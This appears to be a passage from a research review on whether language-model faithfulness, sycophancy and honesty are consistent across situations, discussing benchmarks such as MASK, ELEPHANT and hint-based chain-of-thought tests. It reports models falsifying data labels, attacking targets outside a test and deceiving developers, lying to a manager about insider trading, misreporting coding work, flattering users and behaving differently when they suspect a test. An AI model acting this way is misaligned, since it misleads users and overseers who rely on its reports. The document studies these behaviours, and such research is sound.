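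faithful@k = 1 − (number of ways to pick k attempts from the n − c that omit the hint ÷ number of ways to pick k attempts from all n)

Suppose that 2 of 10 influenced attempts acknowledge the professor. Of the 120 possible sets of three attempts, 56 contain no acknowledgement. Faithful@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, although a single attempt has a 20% chance of acknowledging him.

With the professor hint, faithful@k exceeded 80% after 32 attempts for both Gemma-3-4B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. With the black squares and metadata hints, extra attempts raised the score little for most models, but Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with professor hints is incompleteness, since the models sometimes acknowledge the hint.

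They answer the objection that faithful@k just picks out lucky attempts by arguing that luck would make extra attempts help in much the same way with every hint. Their own data suggest it would not. On the school science questions, Gemma-3-4B acknowledged the professor in 246 of 1,427 influenced cases (17%) and the metadata in 10 of 2,282 (0.4%). If every attempt had the same independent chance of an acknowledgement, 16 attempts would produce at least one about 95% of the time for the professor and 7% of the time for the metadata. Luck alone would therefore produce a steep curve for the professor and a nearly flat one for the metadata. Extra attempts also don't help a monitor that reads only one attempt.

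Zaman and Srivastava's own judge was also inaccurate. They labelled 100 cases by hand and found that only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and that it had missed 69% of the real ones. They therefore repeated the alternative tests on cases where the reasoning contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern held.

Their third argument is stronger. They measured how much a hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by two routes:

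- direct effect: add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it
- indirect effect: leave the hint out of the prompt but insert the reasoning the model wrote with it

The hint had a clear indirect effect in many settings, even when the reasoning never mentioned it. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' transplant experiment. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, which suggests that the model took the answer from the prompt and justified it afterwards. The indirect effect was usually larger with black squares, which suggests that the hint steered the reasoning. A hint test would give both kinds of reasoning the same score.

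### Different failures need different tests

A hint test detects only one kind of failure, so a general claim about faithfulness based on it may not hold for other kinds. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. If that held generally, a developer might train a model to write less. But a model trained to be brief might learn to convey more through each word, which could make hidden content more common. A hint test could not rule this out.

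Established tests also agree poorly with human experts. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several methods with expert labels on logic questions answered by four models. When the test was to insert mistakes into the reasoning, its agreement with the experts ranged from a kappa of .06 to .30, depending on the model. When the test was to cut the reasoning short, as Lanham and colleagues did, kappas ranged from -.15 to .13. So the usefulness of a test also varies with the model.

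Expert labels may not be a reliable standard either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that people cannot observe the billions of parameters that produce an answer, so they may be judging whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful. It concludes that there is no gold standard and all existing measures are proxies. Researchers can build tasks where they know which intermediate steps must have occurred, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), what counts as faithful in those tasks may not generalise to others. It also warns that training a model to improve on one measure may not improve it on the rest.

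### Different cases and different texts

Comparisons between models are also less reliable because each model is influenced in a different set of cases. In Young's experiment, the average share of runs in which a hint succeeded ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Giving each type of hint equal weight removes one source of bias, but the models may still have been influenced on different questions.

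Suppose two models each acknowledge a hint that changed their answer 80% of the time on questions they could have answered confidently without it, and 30% of the time on questions where they would otherwise have guessed. If hints change the first model's answers on 10 confident questions and 90 guesses, its faithfulness rate is (8 + 27)/100, or 35%. If hints change the second model's answers on 60 confident questions and 40 guesses, its rate is (48 + 12)/100, or 60%. The 25-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of questions on which hints changed the models' answers.

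Across Young's 12 models, accuracy without hints correlates at about .69 with the faithfulness rate. The way faithfulness is measured may explain this. When a hint changes a more accurate model's answer, it is more likely to have conflicted with good reasoning, and models seem to acknowledge hints more readily when they conflict with their own reasoning. But more capable models might also be more transparent for other reasons, and 12 models are too few to separate the explanations. Comparing models only on questions where the same hint influenced all of them would help, though few questions might qualify.

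The judge may also be reading raw reasoning from some models and summaries from others. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed users the raw reasoning, while Anthropic showed users a summary but gave software developers the raw text, at least for Claude Opus 4. In the later 30-model replication, the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models provided only summaries.

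Summarising a model's reasoning can make the model look less faithful than it is. If a model acknowledges a hint in 80% of influenced cases and summarising removes a quarter of those acknowledgements, its measured rate is 60%. A difference between an older Claude model and a newer one may therefore reflect a change in what Anthropic publishes, and the same problem affects comparisons between GPT models and open-weight models. Comparisons within one model are safer. For instance, the replication's finding that models acknowledge wrong hints more often than right ones would be misleading only if the summaries dropped a larger share of the acknowledgements of right hints than of wrong ones.

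## Is sycophancy one tendency or several?

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one test, SycEval, and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT. They argue that the results differ because the tests measure different behaviours under one name. If they are right, a sycophancy score, like a faithfulness rate, describes a model only in the kind of situation tested.

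### The Gemini reversal

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers with objections ranging from plain disagreement to a made-up citation. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for personal advice and measured how much more they protected the user's self-image than human advisers did. Many of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

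Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the second paper, wrongly describes both studies as tests of Flash. The two teams also compared Gemini with different sets of models. On SycEval, Gemini was the most sycophantic of only three models, the others being ChatGPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model.

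The scoring method matters even more. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, objects that SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, even from wrong to right. By that count, Gemini was sycophantic in 62.47% of cases, but it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only 9.25%, compared with 14.40% and 18.31% for the other two models. If we count only the harmful changes, Gemini is the least sycophantic model on both tests. This ranking is still uncertain, because a model that starts with fewer right answers has fewer to abandon.

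Gemini's low score on ELEPHANT is also ambiguous. In the 2025 version, Gemini cleared only 18% of the people whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, the lowest rate of eight models. But it also blamed 47% of the people whom Reddit had cleared, the highest rate, so it may just have been harsh. Cheng and colleagues later added a test in which a model is given each side of the same conflict. Gemini told both parties they were not at fault in 15% of cases, the same rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That test doesn't rule out harshness either, since a model that blamed everyone would score zero.

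A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much worse on a similar subject. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most sycophantic of ten models in scenarios about personal and work conflicts. Because the two results come from different versions of Gemini, the reversal is only weak evidence that sycophancy has several forms. Giving the same models several tests and scoring only unwarranted deference would provide stronger evidence.

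### What researchers call sycophancy

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours described in them along two dimensions. The first is whether a model defers to the user's position, meaning a claim or opinion, or to the user as a person. The second is whether it does so explicitly or implicitly.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Drops a correct answer when the user objects | Presents only the evidence that supports the user's opinion |
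| Person | Praises the user's abilities without good reason | Leaves out criticism that might hurt the user's feelings |

Of the 70 papers, 44 cover the first cell, explicit agreement with a user's factual errors, and only one covers implicit flattery of the user's abilities or character.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from -3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the researchers agreed much less about what it is. Behaviours that favour the user's position averaged 1.13 when explicit and 1.20 when implicit. Behaviours directed at the person averaged 1.15 when explicit but 0.14 when implicit. On average, then, the researchers saw unearned praise as sycophantic but were close to neutral about a deferential tone.

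The reliability of a single expert's ratings was .184, about as low as the correlations between Hartshorne and May's tests of children. The reliability of the average rating was .96, the value the Spearman-Brown formula gives for 106 raters. The experts as a group can therefore rank the behaviours dependably, even though any two of them may disagree widely.

Disagreement about a word does not show that the behaviours are unrelated. People could argue over whether boasting counts as extraversion even if everyone who boasted was also talkative. The survey does explain why one team's test may leave out what another team considers central.

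People who read conversations with chatbots also distinguish several kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot seems, and its items form three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Three correlated factors fitted the ratings better than one, but the items were consistent enough to suggest a single overall construct.

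That unity may partly come from the study's design. The raters read conversations with one highly sycophantic chatbot and one that was not. If the first chatbot agreed, flattered and enthused more than the second, the three factors would correlate across conversations even if they were unrelated in ordinary models.

### Do the different forms go together across models?

The independent benchmark Syco-bench gives each model four tests. They measure how much the model:

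- sides with the user over a friend in an argument
- shifts its position towards the user's
- favours an idea because the user is said to have had it
- plays along with delusional statements

Models differed substantially on each Syco-bench test, but scores on different tests were generally only weakly correlated. *PARROT* (2025), which introduces another sycophancy benchmark, puts these correlations below .3. According to Syco-bench's commentary, the tests may measure independent aspects of sycophancy, or some may not measure sycophancy very well. A noisy test would also correlate weakly with the others.

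The scores that Cheng and colleagues published for ELEPHANT show a clearer pattern. ELEPHANT measures validation (reassuring users about their feelings), indirectness (avoiding clear guidance), framing (accepting questionable assumptions) and moral sycophancy (telling both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault). The table gives the correlations between these measures across the 11 models, with the first three scored on the open-ended advice questions.

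| | Indirectness | Framing | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | .11 | .07 | -.04 |
| Indirectness | | .92 | .61 |
| Framing | | | .52 |

Models that avoid giving clear guidance also tend to accept the user's assumptions and to tell both sides of a conflict that they did nothing wrong. How much a model reassures people does not help predict any of these behaviors. This pattern suggests one fairly broad tendency to avoid challenging the user and a separate tendency to offer comfort.

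With only 11 models, the data support the first part of that conclusion much better than the second. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between indirectness and framing runs from about .7 to .98, while the interval for validation and indirectness runs from about -.5 to .7. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, offers unusually little validation on the advice questions. Without it, the three correlations in the top row rise to .48, .27 and .28.

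Even a single form of sycophancy may not be consistent across situations. Cheng and colleagues measured validation again on Reddit posts whose writers had clearly behaved badly. The models' ranking on these posts was almost unrelated to their ranking on the advice questions, with a correlation of -.14, or .29 without Qwen. Indirectness was much more consistent, with a correlation of .85 between the two sets. A model's indirectness therefore seems to carry over from ordinary advice to cases of wrongdoing, but its readiness to reassure people may not.

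### Topic, task and form of pressure

Sycophancy varies greatly with the subject of a conversation. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was also higher when users pushed back (18%, compared with 9% when they did not), though users who push back may be discussing more contentious matters. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* found that many of its ten models were more sycophantic in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work.

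The user's task matters too. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote over 11,000 prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim. AI judges estimated how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. The score comes from the slope of a line:

log-odds of the claim in the reply = constant + slope × log-odds of the claim in the prompt

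The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. If a model is at 50% when the user seems neutral, a score of 28 means it would move to about 65% when the user seems 90% sure. With a score of 70, it would move to about 82%.

In ordinary conversation, the current flagship models scored from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user gave an instruction that assumed the claim was true, such as a writing task, their scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. All 18 models in the study deferred more when given such instructions than in conversation. Following an instruction is often what the user wants, so Botas and colleagues kept only instructions where the truth of the claim clearly mattered.

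Level consistency therefore fails, as it did for faithfulness. The ranking of models is more stable, at least when only the wording changes. Two AI models wrote the prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's, but the order of the models hardly changed. Either set of prompts would give nearly the same answer about which model panders least in conversation, but the scores themselves would be misleading.

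Smaller changes in the form of pressure can affect models in opposite ways. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval with three small models. SycEval includes objections made before and after the model answers, and Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy when the objection came first. But at the two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objections suggested an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues added a suggested answer to the late objections, models followed the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When early and late objections both suggested an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

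Part of the effect of naming an answer may come from how switches are counted. If a model abandons its answer when the user hasn't suggested another, it can switch to any of the remaining options, but only one of them counts as following the user.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 7.8 points. The effect of the situation therefore depended on the model, even though the detail that changed had nothing to do with flattery or social pressure. The two instructions were also worded slightly differently, so their position may not explain the whole effect.

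### Separate directions inside the model

Comparing scores across models cannot show whether two behaviours come from the same internal process. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared process directly in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared sycophantic agreement, in which a model accepts a claim it can tell is false, with sycophantic praise and with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. In one of their examples, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model both agrees and calls the user brilliant.

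A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for responses that showed a behaviour and for responses that did not. They then calculated:

direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. If responses with praise average (3, 1) and the rest average (1, 1), the direction for praise is the difference, (2, 0). If responses with sycophantic agreement average (1, 4) and the rest average (1, 1), the direction for agreement is (0, 3). These directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Identical directions would have a cosine similarity of 1.

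In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in the early layers (similarity of about .99). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about .07, so the model represented agreeing with a true claim differently from agreeing with a false one, even though both replies repeat the user's answer. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both across the layers.

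A direction might reflect a behaviour without affecting it. To test this, the researchers added a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model was writing, a method called steering. If both forms of sycophancy depended on the same process, steering one should also change the other. In Qwen3-30B, steering sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 points across the layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by only 1.0 point. The largest side effects came from steering praise in Llama-3.1-8B, which changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of the most affected other behaviour by 7.9 points.

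The separation between agreement and praise was partly built into the materials, because the researchers varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently and inserted the praise themselves. The praise direction may therefore represent the presence of compliments in a text more than any tendency to flatter. The researchers also tested the agreement directions on more natural conversations, where steering still worked but less selectively. They had no natural benchmark for praise.

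Sycophancy can be divided into separate tendencies in some models but not in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, a model first corrects a false claim and then gives in, while in opinion sycophancy it first stays neutral and then adopts the user's view. The similarity between the internal directions representing the two was .84 in Gemma-3-12B and -.11 in Llama-3.1-8B.

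One test of this used probes, simple classifiers that detect sycophancy from a model's activations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic response above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score .50. A probe trained on factual sycophancy scored .91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma but only .61 in Llama. Steering results followed the same pattern, with each direction working about equally well on both kinds of sycophancy in Gemma but much better on its own kind in Llama.

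So there may be no general answer to whether sycophancy is one tendency or several, even for two behaviours as similar as these. Baez and colleagues tested only two models, and they acknowledge that the factual and opinion examples may have differed in ways unrelated to sycophancy. But such differences should have affected both models, so they don't easily explain why factual and opinion sycophancy were separate in Llama but not in Gemma.

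### The case for a single tendency

The most common argument for treating sycophancy as one tendency is that all its forms have the same origin. Developers usually train a model on responses that people prefer, and people often prefer to be agreed with, reassured and praised. A model that learned from this to seek approval in general would show every form of sycophancy. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that this preference training is the main cause of sycophancy.

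Preference data only partly supports this argument. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred responses contained more validation and more indirectness than rejected ones, but the differences were small. In one set of advice questions, 38% of preferred responses offered validation, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in framing, so preferences cannot easily explain why models accept users' assumptions so readily.

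*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument more directly by measuring sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The second is for the model after it has learned from example responses, and the third is for the finished model, after preference training and any later stages.

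| Form of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 66%, 53%, 43% | 78%, 61%, 68% | 59%, 51%, 46% |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 71%, 92%, 92% | 72%, 80%, 94% | 72%, 85%, 94% |
| Social sycophancy | 41%, 77%, 75% | 53%, 84%, 87% | 48%, 75%, 74% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Learning from examples made all three models less likely to drop a correct answer but more likely to echo opinions and protect the user's self-image. This suggests more than one tendency, since a single tendency should not move in both directions at once. The exact size of these changes is uncertain because base models often continue a text instead of replying to it, which makes them hard to compare with chatbots.

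Reducing one form of sycophancy can reduce others, which is another argument that it is one tendency. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic used synthetic training data to cut sycophancy about relationships by roughly half in Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. This shows that the tendency is shared across topics, but not that agreement and flattery are the same tendency.

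Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained separate copies of Llama-3-8B against validation, indirectness and framing, and tested them on questions held back from training. The figures are percentage points above the human rate on open-ended advice questions.

| Trained against | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 73 | 30 |
| Validation | -12 | 36 | 27 |
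| Indirectness | 6 | -4 | 18 |
| Framing | 53 | 67 | 32 |

Training against indirectness almost eliminated the excess validation, and training against validation halved the excess indirectness. This looks like a shared tendency, but the model may have learned the two habits separately, because training responses that give blunt advice probably also contain less reassurance. The effect did not extend to conflicts, where the copy trained against indirectness told both sides that they were not at fault in 75% of cases, up from 68%.

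These results are compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate directions, because steering shows only that two behaviours can change independently. If some companies train against both agreement and praise while others train against neither, the two will correlate across models even if they share no mechanism inside any model. Earlier researchers successfully steered "sycophancy" as a whole. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for both agreement and praise, so it can change the two together.

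A correlation across models also doesn't show what will happen when a developer changes one behaviour. Indirectness and framing correlate at .92 across the ELEPHANT models, but training against indirectness lowered it by 77 points and framing by only 12. Validation and indirectness are almost uncorrelated across the same models, but training against either one greatly reduced the other. Someone choosing between models can use a low indirectness score as a sign that a model will also question their assumptions, but a developer who reduces indirectness in one model would still have to test whether it now questions users' assumptions more often.

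## Is a model that is honest in one situation honest in others?

A language model can be almost perfectly honest in one test and deceive people in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both for the same model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, and its methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers.

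The level of honesty clearly differs between these tasks, but the tasks differ in so many ways that we can learn little from the gap. To learn whether honesty carries over from one situation to another, we need tests that vary the situation but identify lies in the same way.

### Lies, ignorance and role-play

Models make false statements for several reasons, and a test that counts them all as dishonesty can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model always states what it believes but is mistaken about 5% of history questions and 40% of tax questions. The test would rate it 95% honest on history and 60% honest on tax.

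The MASK benchmark avoids this because it compares a model's statement with the model's own neutral answer, not with the truth. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no belief on the matter and do not count its statement as a lie. Their automated labels matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases. When they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier statement, its answers agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time, so most of these lies were probably not misunderstandings.

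A model's honesty score is the share of examples on which it does not lie, including those where it evades the question or has no belief. The table gives Ren and colleagues' results for five of their 32 models. The last column shows how often the model lied when it had a belief and committed to an answer.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or no belief | Honesty score | Lies among committed answers |
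|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest honesty score of the 32 models, mainly because it seldom has a belief to contradict. Llama 3.1 405B has almost the same score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lied in a much larger share of its committed answers.

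Role-play is harder to classify. Ren and colleagues excluded obviously fictional settings. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that a model told to play a character may sincerely adopt the character's false beliefs, in which case it is not lying. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception more broadly, as any output that conveys the opposite of a truth available to the model and would, if believed, help the model carry out its instructions. A model that bluffs in party games but never misinforms a user is inconsistent under the broad definition and consistently honest under the narrow one.

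### MASK scores across scenarios

MASK contains six types of scenario. The percentages, from Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, show each type's share of the benchmark's 500 private examples.

- Known facts (20.6%): the situation rewards misstating a widely documented fact.
- Provided facts (27%): the model's instructions reveal a fact privately but encourage a false account of it.
- Doubling down (11%): the model has already stated a falsehood and must confirm or correct it.
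- Fabricated statistics (8.4%): the task invites invented or altered figures.
- Continuations (20.6%): the user wants more of a draft that contains falsehoods.
- Disinformation (12.4%): the user requests misleading material.

Averaged across models, no type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, but individual models may still be inconsistent. The averages would also be equal if half the models lied mainly about known facts and the other half mainly in disinformation scenarios. Ren and colleagues' table of results can't be used to check this because it gives only each model's total.

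Some evidence suggests that a model's honesty differs between scenarios. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for known and provided facts and smaller for other scenarios, such as statistics.

Whether GPT-4o lies depends a great deal on the particular prompt, but also on chance. It lied on 44.5% of examples in a single run, and at least once in ten runs of the same prompt on 63.0%. On that 63.0%, it therefore lied roughly 71% of the time (44.5 ÷ 63.0).

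Scores on the leaderboard range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 49.1%. The prompt writers were trying to make seven models lie, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, so the benchmark may be harder for those models than for later ones.

A high MASK score does not guarantee a high score on other honesty tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 95.4% on MASK but 80.0% on questions with false premises. Among earlier Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did best on MASK, while Opus 4.6 did best on false premises. Models can differ even more in how honestly they report on finished work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing another Anthropic system card, gives the rate of dishonest code summaries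 as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Does thinking first make a model more honest?

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In an example from DoubleBind, a dataset they wrote, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. If the user corrects the manager, they lose a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. The researchers also added losses for honesty to an existing dataset, DailyDilemmas. In one of its scenarios, a player can win an online match by exploiting a bug, or report the bug and lose the prize money.

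The models had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option. When they had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, though less strongly as the downsides of honesty grew. Reasoning first made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect, except in Gemini 3 Flash, where the amount of reasoning made little difference. Experiments on people, by contrast, tend to find that they are more honest under time pressure.

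Reasoning helps less consistently on MASK. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1% on the leaderboard with extended thinking and 72.3% without it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scores about 49% either way. OpenAI's o3-mini scores 49.7% at low reasoning effort and 46.8% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* also cites an earlier study in which prompting for step-by-step reasoning made some models more deceptive.

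Yuan and colleagues argue that reasoning helps because deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. They paraphrased the dilemmas, sampled new answers to the same prompts, and added random noise to the models' activations. All three changes flipped deceptive answers to honest ones more often than the reverse.

The results from resampling are weaker evidence than they seem, because deceptive answers must flip at a higher rate than honest ones whenever honest answers are more common. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice and gives 80 honest answers each time. If 10 answers change from honest to deceptive, another 10 must change from deceptive to honest to keep the total at 80. The flip rate is then 10/80, or 12.5%, for honest answers and 10/20, or 50%, for deceptive ones, even though the same number of answers changed in each direction. Much the same is true of paraphrasing, unless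 the original wording was special in some way.

A better test compares equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. The researchers took pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same recommendation, recorded the model's internal state at the end of each, and moved gradually from one state to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation stayed the same along the whole path for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In Qwen 3 4B, it stayed the same for every pair. When the researchers added strong noise to Qwen, it stayed the same for 172 honest and 164 deceptive pairs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Honesty therefore seems more stable than deception inside Gemma, but the evidence for Qwen is weak.

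Reasoning helped different models in different dilemmas. For each pair of models, Yuan and colleagues compared the scenarios in which reasoning changed a deceptive recommendation to an honest one:

overlap = scenarios that changed in both models ÷ scenarios that changed in at least one

The average overlap was .17. If reasoning changed the answers to 29 scenarios in each of two models, about 8 or 9 of those scenarios would be the same. The overlap is low, but probably higher than chance. Since the models' immediate answers were honest about 80% of the time, reasoning could correct at most about 20% of scenarios in a typical model. Two unrelated sets of that size would have an overlap of about .11.

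These results suggest that the models share a tendency to recommend honesty but differ in which situations override it. These differences would amount to an if-then profile only if they were stable. One could test this by running each model twice and checking whether its exceptions in the second run overlap more with its own exceptions in the first than with another model's. If deceptive answers are mostly accidents of sampling, even two runs of the same model would share few exceptions.

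The study also tested how well Gemini 3 Flash could predict Gemma 3 27B's recommendations from Gemma's written reasoning, with any statement of the decision cut off. Gemini was right for about 97% of the texts that led to honest recommendations and 53% of those that led to deceptive ones. As a monitor, it would have caught about half of the deceptive recommendations with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. This is better than random guessing, which would also have flagged half of the honest texts, although Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% figure as chance.

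All this concerns advice to a user with a dilemma. A model that recommends honesty to someone else may still misreport its own work.

### Pressure, incentives and instructions

Small changes to a task can alter how honestly a model behaves. In Apollo's experiment with data labels, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, compared with the 34 expected at the original rate. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, explicitly ruling out internet access reduced the number of runs with attacks from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. Ren and colleagues gave two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, a general instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised their MASK scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points.

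A model under pressure can also lie while openly explaining the lie in its written reasoning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model managed a share portfolio for a struggling company and received an insider tip. When the model reported its trades to its manager, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using the tip, then gave a misleading account.

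One model may be consistently more honest than another, even if how honest each one is varies by situation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to acknowledge a broken search tool ten times as often. In Apollo's task, Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, about 200 times Astra's rate. Astra was more honest in all three cases, but its advantage varied too much to predict the others from any one ratio. A comparison of only two models is also weak evidence about whether such rankings hold in general.

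### Who is being deceived?

Models may treat users differently from third parties. In some MASK scenarios, the model lies directly to the user, while in others it writes something that could mislead another audience. Astra rarely misled users about its work but sometimes deceived outside developers in the simulated attacks, which suggests a possible difference. However, the attacks involved a harder task and a different goal. A clean test would change only the listener and keep the lie and the incentive the same.

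Deceiving an opponent in a game seems to have little to do with lying under pressure. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the imposter in a social deception game. Over 1,152 games, each 10-point increase in MASK score went with 8% lower odds of winning. The 95% confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 6% higher, so there may be no relationship. Winning also takes skill, and the rules require the imposter to deceive, so a model that does poorly is not necessarily reluctant to lie.

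### Does the model think it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave honestly only when it expects someone to check. Apollo found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Anthropic withheld full results from its blackmail and related tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason, according to a system card passage quoted by Simon Willison.

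Awareness of being in a simulation could also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the UK AI Security Institute's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, its behaviour would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real developers.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer times for Astra. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Counting only the tasks where neither model did so gives a rough estimate of how much test awareness affected the result. Astra had about 57% fewer flags in those tasks, so expressed awareness does not explain its advantage. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the flags covered other misbehaviour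 as well as deception.

Anthropic has instead changed the models' activations to suppress evaluation awareness. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give more misaligned responses. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same unofficial notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception. The effect seems to depend on the behaviour, and perhaps on the model.

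Difficult tests may predict ordinary behaviour poorly whether or not models recognise that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed earlier conversations with GPT-5.4 to forecast which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A forecast from deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

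### Do lie detectors work on new kinds of lies?

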